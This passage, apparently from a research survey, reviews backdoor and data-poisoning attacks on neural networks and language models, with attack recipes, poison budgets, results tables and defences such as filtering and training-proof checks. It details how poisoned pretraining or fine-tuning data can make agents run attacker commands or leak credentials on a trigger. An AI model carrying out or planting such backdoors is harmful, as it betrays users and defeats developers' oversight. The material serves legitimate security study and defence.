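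Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest kind of undetectability, against even a tester with unlimited computing power. Their result applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer departs from honest training only in the first layer's random numbers. A tester's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 therefore gives a bound of roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Unusually, the backdoor key lets the trainer change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which could make a face-matching system treat two different people as the same person.

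All of these attackers write weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labelled data can't achieve the same secrecy. Such an attacker has to teach the model, by example, a rule for which inputs count as triggered. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

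Those examples are hard to obtain in practice, because a defender may have no triggered inputs until an attack has happened. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

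The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. The user repeats this many times with a fresh $u$ and takes the most common answer, which is very unlikely to be wrong even if the program always gets $x+y$ wrong when asked directly.

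A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. To get a trustworthy answer for a suspicious input, the customer picks two random points on a straight line through it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two outputs back to the suspicious input. If the model returns 12 at a distance of one unit and 14 at two units in the same direction, the answer is 10. The backdoor can corrupt only a small share of inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy, so random points are probably clean. The customer repeats the procedure with new random points and takes the median answer.

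This needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. But it loses a lot of precision, because extending the line magnifies small errors. The basic theorem allows the error to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of variables. With 100 variables, a model that is usually right to within a dollar yields answers guaranteed only to within $2,000. A refined version loses less precision if the noise in the correct labels is harmless.

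Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. The methods assume nothing about the model except its average accuracy, which the customer can measure. But they do require knowledge of the task. For example, the linear method works only if the correct answers are close to linear, and both the linear and polynomial methods need ordinary inputs to be spread evenly over a known region. Nobody has shown that reading traffic signs or answering questions has a structure this simple, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence.

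Randomized smoothing, a more familiar remedy, requires fewer assumptions about the task. The customer adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need a bigger change, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one. Adding more noise also makes the model less accurate.

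### Checking the training itself

The customer could instead demand evidence of how the trainer produced the weights. The random-features backdoor shows that this evidence must cover the random numbers as well as the program and the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of which is honest, generate them jointly.

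The most direct check is to repeat the whole training run and compare the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, rejects this as unworkable because it would take as much computing power as the original run and expose the trainer's data, weights and settings. Secrecy matters less when the customer supplied the data, but the check would still require that much computing power.

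*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a cheaper check. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and measures how far the result is from the logged weights. With $\theta_i$ for a checkpoint, $\hat x_i$ for the data used next, $g$ for the training step and $d$ for a measure of distance, each interval has to satisfy

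$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\,g(\theta_i,\hat x_i)\big)\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small numerical differences between one computer and another.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that checking every interval amounts to repeating the training, so the verifier has to balance compute against the chance of missing something. If the log has 1,000 equal intervals, checking 10 at random takes 1% of the original run's compute. A trainer who slipped undeclared data into 100 of the 1,000 intervals would be caught about 65% of the time, and one who did so in a single interval only 1% of the time. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the log's 1,000 checkpoints would also take up 140 terabytes, even without the extra information needed to resume training from each one.

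Proof-of-learning was meant for disputes over who owns a model, where a thief wants to fake a training log with less compute than training takes. A hired trainer can use more. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace the data points in a log with others that produce the same change in the weights, to within the check's tolerance, so the log passes even though it lists the wrong data.

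*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which must withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. The trainer must commit to the order of the data before training starts, which prevents them from searching for convenient substitutes afterwards. The trainer still has to store checkpoints, and the verifier still has to repeat part of the run.

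Cryptographic proofs could spare the verifier that work. The trainer publishes a commitment, which acts as a sealed fingerprint of the data and weights, and then a short proof that a stated calculation on the data produced the weights. The verifier learns nothing else about either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this for adapters. Checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, but proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with the smaller of two adapters, so proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. If each step covers one passage of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), the same hardware would need around 260 years for a trillion tokens. Proofs for training all the weights would take even longer, because restricting training to adapters makes the calculation about ten times smaller.

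Proofs that a finished model ran correctly take much less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. These proofs rule out a secret swap of models, but a backdoored model still passes if it is the one the provider committed to.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for proving the training of language models. Its guarantee prevents a trainer from swapping in other weights, changing the declared architecture or objective, or overstating how well the weights score on a public set of texts. It does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model can still achieve the reported score. The guarantee is therefore close to a tamper-proof version of the acceptance test.

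Even a perfect proof of the entire training run would not rule out poisoned data. If the agreed training set contains mislabelled stop signs with stickers, an honest trainer will produce a backdoored classifier, and the log, the commitment and the repeated run will all match. The same happens if fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint that contains a backdoor and the proof covers only the fine-tuning.

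Checks on the training process are therefore most useful to a customer who supplies the data, the code and the starting weights and buys only computing power. They would have exposed the trainer in *BadNets*, who added doctored images to the customer's training set. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that a customer who is also paying for expertise is much harder to protect. If the contractor chooses or cleans the data, the customer can verify that training used exactly that data but still has to trust the contractor about what it contains.

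## What can an attacker do who controls only some of the training data?

A developer that trains its own models doesn't have to trust a hired trainer, but it still gets much of its data from other people. Any of them could supply poisoned examples without access to the training code, settings or weights. The developer's own training run then builds the backdoor into the model.

*Diversity Matters* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to poison, formalises this poisoning-only attacker. Let $D$ be a clean dataset of $N$ labelled images and $r$ the poisoning rate, so that the poison budget is $rN$ images, rounded down. Within that budget, the attacker picks a set $S$ of images from outside the target class, adds the trigger to each and changes its label to $y_t$. With $A(x)$ again standing for the image $x$ with the trigger added, the developer trains on

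$$\widetilde{D}\;=\;\big(D\setminus\{(x_j,y_j): j\in S\}\big)\;\cup\;\{(A(x_j),\,y_t): j\in S\}$$

The developer chooses the network and trains it however it likes.

### What the attacker can change

Under the formula, the attacker can replace images already in the dataset. Someone who republishes a dataset could do this, but a driver who uploads photographs to a shared collection can only add new ones. Adding images is often enough, because the triggered examples only have to be included in training.

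Control over labels matters more. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they alter the labels, the inputs or both, and puts most backdoor attacks in the group that alters both. It also cites an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, which might suit a dishonest image labeler.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes examples from other classes and relabels them as the target class. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech". Anyone who reads the tweet will suspect the label. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples already belong to the target class, so their labels don't raise this suspicion. Clean-label attacks are harder to make work, because the model can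 learn to predict the label from the text without relying on the trigger.

Language models are trained in several stages, which gives attackers more places to intervene, but most data suppliers can reach only one stage. Someone who publishes a web page may get text into the pretraining data, while a contractor may write examples for post-training. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive all the clean training that follows.

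### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the task, the rest of the training data, the network's architecture, or none of these. Someone without access to the developer's model can train a substitute on a similar task and design the poison to work against the substitute. A crude dirty-label attack needs little of this knowledge, because almost any network can learn to associate a yellow sticker with "80 km/h". Knowledge helps an attacker who wants to disguise the poison or use less of it. For instance, *Diversity Matters* selects images by comparing them with one another, which requires access to the dataset.

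Papers use "black-box" for attackers with very different amounts of knowledge. The black-box attacker in *Diversity Matters* has the entire clean training set and lacks only the details of the model and its training. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a black-box attacker doesn't know the developer's task, model or data and must rely on public substitute models and synthetic examples. The same paper's white-box attacker knows the architecture and the kind of data, but can still only poison the training data.

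### An attacker who knows very little

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. The attacker wanted a face-recognition system, of the kind that opens office doors, to mistake one person for another. The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and the attacker made the poisoned examples from a separate set of faces.

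In the simplest attack, the attacker took one photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the trained model gave the wrong name for the original photograph and for 20 new noisy copies. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without the poisoned copies. Five copies were enough because the backdoor had to work only for near-copies of a single photograph.

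A backdoor that anyone can use took more examples. When the trigger was purple sunglasses pasted digitally onto faces, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%. That is less than 0.01% of the dataset, but the average person in it had only about 470 photographs, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of the images under such a target's name. Another trigger, a random pattern blended faintly into the whole picture, worked 97% of the time with 115 poisoned images, provided the attacker made the pattern stronger when using the backdoor than in training.

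The attack was less reliable with real glasses. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing them and trained on a mixture of real and digitally edited photographs, always leaving out the person they would test. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked in every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs with 200 poisoned images.

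This attacker knows little but has full control over the labels of the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues imagined an insider or intruder in the team that collects and labels a company's data. An outsider whose photographs go to an honest labeller could not carry out these attacks.

### Poison with correct labels

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that mislabelled poison can be easy to detect. They put 100 dirty-label images into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean. They ranked all the training images by that classifier's loss, which tends to be high when a label is wrong. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

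The obvious remedy, adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. If the target is "bird", the attacker adds a small pattern to photographs of birds, but the model can recognise the bird and ignore the pattern. Even when a quarter of the target class's images carried the trigger, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise:

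1. The attacker takes a photograph of a bird that has the correct label.
2. Using a substitute model, the attacker alters the pixels so that the model finds the bird as hard to classify as possible. The alteration is small enough that a person still sees a bird.
3. The attacker adds the trigger.
4. The photograph goes into the training set, still labelled "bird".

With $f_s$ for the substitute model and $\varepsilon$ for the largest alteration allowed, the second step looks for

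$$x_{\text{hard}}\;=\;\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;L\big(f_s(x'),\,y\big)$$

This is the usual method for making an adversarial example, applied to the training data. The developer's model can no longer rely on the shape of the bird, so it learns the trigger instead. Turner and colleagues checked this by tracking the loss during training. The loss was low on poisoned images but stayed high on the same images with the trigger removed.

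With 75 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes, without noticeably changing accuracy on clean images. The first version put a conspicuous trigger in one corner of the image and failed when the developer randomly flipped and cropped images during training, as many developers do. Repeating the trigger in all four corners solved this. With a much fainter trigger, the attack needed about 300 images, or 6% of the target class.

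Turner and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure and has data similar to the developer's. They also tried a substitute model with a quite different architecture, trained on another dataset. The attack was weaker but still worked much better than adding the trigger to unaltered bird images.

### Getting by with less knowledge

To make a picture of a bird hard to recognise, the attacker needs a substitute model that can tell birds from the task's other classes, and training one requires examples of those classes. A contributor may not have these. Someone who sends their own photographs to a face-recognition project, for instance, may not know who else is in it. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement. Its attacker has images of the target class, knows roughly what the task is, and can collect public images of other things.

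The attacker trains a substitute model on the public images, then briefly on the target class. Where Turner and colleagues made the bird harder to recognise and used an arbitrary trigger, Narcissus leaves the bird alone and computes a trigger that makes the substitute more confident that it is looking at a bird. With $D_t$ for the target-class images and $\delta$ for the pattern to add, it looks for

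$$\delta^{*}\;=\;\underset{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{(x,t)\in D_t} L\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

The attacker adds this pattern to a few correctly labelled birds. Later, a stronger version of it makes the developer's model classify other things as birds. Zeng and colleagues compared success rates at very small poison budgets:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus (clean-label) | Turner and colleagues (clean-label) | BadNets trigger (dirty-label) |
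|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 25 | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.1% |
| PubFig, faces | 3 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 50 | 85.8% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because that method had needed 75 to 300 images on CIFAR-10. Every attack that used a substitute model also had one with the same architecture as the developer's, although Zeng and colleagues report that Narcissus tolerates a mismatch. Narcissus needs fewer poisoned images, but the attacker can't choose the trigger because the attack computes the pattern. This makes it closer to a universal adversarial patch.

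*Checkerboard* (2026) also does without a substitute model. Its attacker designs the trigger from a formula before seeing any training image, knowing only that the task is to classify natural photographs. The attacker still needs images of the target class to make the poison, and the share of those images they have to poison varies by dataset.

### Poisoned instructions

After pretraining, developers fine-tune language models on pairs of instructions and answers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists existing datasets, other models and human writers as sources of these pairs, and describes human-annotated and open-source data as especially exposed to poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds that developers often use outside contractors, and that an attacker might become one.

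*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who poisons training data through public contributions. Some open collections invited anyone to submit tasks, and OpenAI used prompts that customers had typed into its website. The attacker wanted a model to judge any text that mentioned a certain film character as positive. Wan and colleagues put 100 poisoned examples into five training datasets and tested the model on 13 tasks it had not trained on. When the poisoned examples had incorrect labels ("dirty labels"), the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that contained the character's name.

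With clean labels, this fell to 55.6%, or 77.6% with 400 examples. The attacker chose correctly labelled positive texts that mentioned the name often and that a substitute model rated as negative. As with the altered birds, the model learns more from the trigger when the rest of the example is a poor guide to its label. Such poison would still work if the developer's own staff relabelled the texts.

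*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that open-ended questions may have no correct label to compare an answer with. An inspector can then judge only whether the answer looks acceptable. The poisoned answers in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) contain only a single word of agreement, yet the trained model produces harmful text when the trigger is present. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes another attack that rewrites only the instruction, for example in biblical style, and leaves the answer unchanged.

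### Poisoned human feedback

Developers also train models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator writes a prompt, sees two answers from the model and marks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word. The annotator chooses prompts and preferences but can't write the answers, unlike someone who writes instruction data. The harmful prompts don't look out of place, because developers collect such prompts to teach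 the model to refuse.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public dataset of preferences from Anthropic. Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, reduced how often the reward model preferred the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. The model's accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change.

Getting the backdoor into the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data as getting it into the reward model. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, it appeared only when the attacker had poisoned around 5% of the comparisons, which would be over 2,000. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator no longer influences training directly. Poisoning 3% was enough if this stage ran for twice as long, or if the backdoor only had to work on a single topic, such as murder.

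The attacker gets a more general backdoor in return. The secret word worked on kinds of harmful requests that the model had not seen in training, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not generalise this way.

Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker. They assumed that nobody checks the annotators' choices and that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the language model, which lets one annotator's prompts influence both stages of training. A developer could weaken the attack by having one person write each prompt and another compare the answers.

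### Recent attacks on language models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attacker who can add documents to the pretraining text but knows nothing about the architecture, the other data, the later training or the finished model's conversation format. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters, then post-trained them on only clean data to become agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

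One kind of poison worked poorly when the attacker did not know the conversation format. When the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger, using 32 public formats other than the real one, the backdoor in the largest model worked on 3.2% of test prompts. When the documents instead stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system behaves, the backdoor worked on 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training on conversations overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

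Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. In both cases the victim supplies the trigger, which is a file path containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, success fell to 10.5%. The poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens.

Other triggers require the attacker to know more. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so the attacker has to know the format of the fine-tuning data and roughly how the model divides text into tokens. The attacker has to know both precisely to make the backdoor respond to one exact length. Both are public for many open-weight models.

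Some recent attacks keep the planted behaviour out of the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens to teach language models a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training text. They computed the poison using gradients, which requires a model. They intended the technique for a benign use, in which a dataset's owner could use the secret to prove that somebody had trained on the dataset.

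In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short answers to ordinary questions while under instructions to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target, even when they were from a different family than the model that wrote the data. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the developer is training. But the attacker supplied every training example in the main experiments and half of them in the backdoor version. Success depended more on the poisoned share of the dataset than on the number of examples.

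### What the developer can still do

The developer still controls everything that happens after the data arrives, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences for use before, during and after training.

Filtering works best on examples that contradict their labels. Wan and colleagues trained a model briefly on poisoned instruction data and then discarded the examples with the highest loss. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half of the dirty-label poison. Retraining on the rest cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 35.2% and lowered accuracy by 3 points. After six passes through the data instead of two, however, the model had learned the poison, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

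A filter that removes unusual inputs can miss every poisoned input. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of face images furthest from the average, and none of the removed images was poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues tested data filters under conditions as favourable to the developer as they could make them. The filters caught every example of a standard backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word. Against Phantom Transfer, filters based on word counts or on another model's judgement caught at most 6% of examples, about the same rate at which they flagged clean data. This was true even when the judging model had a full description of the attack and its target.

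Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced how often GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan as its favourite from 78% to 24%, but raised the figure for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human readers would notice anything.

Even a very good filter may leave enough poison in pretraining data for a weakened backdoor to survive. A filter that caught 99.5% of the poison in Hu and colleagues' corpus would reduce it from 0.1% of the text to 0.0005%. In a single training run at that lower rate, the rare-string backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full rate.

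Changes to the training procedure can also weaken an attack. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the success rate of Wan and colleagues' attack to 21.4%, because the model learned the ordinary examples sooner than the poisoned ones. It also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a defence that selects trustworthy examples during training, cut the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack from 93% to 12% on CIFAR-10.

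The developer can also examine the finished model. Checking its accuracy on each class may reveal heavy clean-label poisoning. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the model misclassified all clean images of that class. Subtler changes are harder to find. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every test of the Phantom Transfer model without a trigger, but it also did so in 30% of tests of a clean model, and it worked much less well on the backdoored version.

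The attack by Hu and colleagues has to end in a command, so they recommend checking commands before they run, limiting what the agent may do, and asking a person to confirm risky steps. These defenses don't depend on finding the poison or guessing the trigger, but they don't protect against a payload that consists only of words, such as a preference for one politician.

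## How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

The attacks in the previous section used from three photographs to 100 million tokens of text. Some researchers stated these amounts as counts and others as shares of the dataset. Either figure can be converted into the other within a single experiment, but the choice matters when someone uses the result to predict what would happen with a larger dataset.

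The poison budget is $k=rN$, where $N$ is again the size of the training set and $r$ is the poisoning rate. If an attack needs a fixed rate, the budget must grow in proportion to the dataset. A rate of 0.1% is 12 million tokens in a corpus of 12 billion, 260 million in a corpus of 260 billion, and 10 billion in a corpus of 10 trillion. Few attackers could get that much text into a training set, so the developers with the most data would be the safest. If an attack needs a fixed count, extra clean data gives no protection. A bigger corpus even helps the attacker, because the developer has to gather text from more sources.

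There are plausible arguments for both a fixed rate and a fixed count. Doubling the clean data halves the relative weight of the backdoor term in the averaged loss, which suggests a fixed rate. But a developer with twice as much text usually trains for twice as many steps, so each poisoned document still shifts the weights once. The extra clean documents don't contain the trigger and may do little to reverse that shift, which suggests a fixed count.

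### From 0.1% to 250 documents

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the training data. They pretrained language models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and let the attacker write 0.1% of the text. They then post-trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless assistants.

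Three of Zhang and colleagues' attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt, which might contain private information, and one made it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack, without a trigger, taught the model to favour one product over another or to treat a false comparison as true. All but the harmful-request attack measurably survived post-training, and the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. They tried lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack. That attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

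Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so lowering the poisoning rate also lowered the number of poisoned examples. The results therefore could not show whether the rate or the number mattered.

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues separated them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents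 at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The payload was again gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a model assigns to an average token, so random text scores high. When adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity by 50, the generated text was visibly degraded. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

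The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up this share of the largest corpus:

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}}\;=\;\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\;\approx\;0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens. If the attack had needed that rate at every model size, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 9 million poisoned tokens.

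Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also published charts showing when the backdoor appeared during training. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250. The larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the small one, and perhaps slightly fewer.

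Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out a real dilution effect. The runs with half and twice the usual data are the best check because they change the amount of clean text without changing the model. They show no clear dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

### Testing the count more widely

Souly and colleagues also tested a wider range of conditions in experiments that needed less compute. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open model family whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, and included some poisoned text. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The starting checkpoint also made little difference, whether it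 came from a quarter, half or almost all of the way through the original training.

The attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled a larger part of each training batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one, however many poisoned examples it contains. In the test with different checkpoints, the batches consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the model learned the backdoor after about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread more thinly, which would make each one more effective if this explanation is right.

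They also tested fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted an equation to the results, which in the notation above is

$$\text{attack success rate}\;\approx\;0.86\cdot N^{-0.86^{\,k}}$$

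As $k$ grows, $0.86^k$ shrinks towards zero, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The equation is only a rough description. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different one. This one also can't predict a success rate above 86%, although one of their poisoned models complied with 96% of triggered requests.

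The pattern held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success across three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate they tried to 90 at the lowest. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't choose the learning rate and may not know it.

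The order of the training data also mattered. When the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and a long stretch of clean examples followed, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. So clean data can remove a backdoor if enough of it comes afterwards. In most of these experiments, though, the poison was scattered throughout training, so the trigger kept appearing until near the end.

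Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, look for a mathematical reason. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The trigger moves a point in a fixed direction by a distance $\alpha$, which is the trigger's strength. If the neuron can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as $r^{-1/2}$ as the poisoning rate $r$ falls. If it can also learn a new feature from the data, the strength grows only as $r^{-1/4}$. In the second case, an attacker who cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 needs a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times.

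They describe this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count. The connection is weak, because in both formulas an attacker who keeps the same trigger must also keep the same poisoning rate. The analysis helps explain why a low rate can require little from the attacker, but not why extra clean data would fail to dilute the poison.

### Payloads that take more poison

Producing gibberish or switching language is simple to learn. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried a harder payload in fine-tuning. Their backdoored agent carries out the user's request as usual, but when the system date reaches 2026 it also sends the user's credentials to the attacker. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

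The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and it worked regularly only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

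The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 models with a working backdoor also sent the credentials on more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 5 of 36 when they did not. For some payloads, the share may matter more than the number of poisoned examples, as it did in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

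Hu and colleagues gave the attacker a harder task, because their command-running backdoor had to survive clean post-training. They pretrained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In post-training, the models learned first from about 150,000 examples of instructions, command-line tasks and safe answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

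The table gives results for poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The natural trigger is the file path containing a company's name, and the rare string is a trigger the attacker has to plant. Each figure is an average over three training runs. In every column except the last, success means that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Same stage, per single attempt |
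|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Natural path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Natural path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

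Attack success was low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format Hu and colleagues used to test them. The backdoor appeared once instruction training taught them the format, and the later stages changed little. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the problem, even if they knew the trigger.

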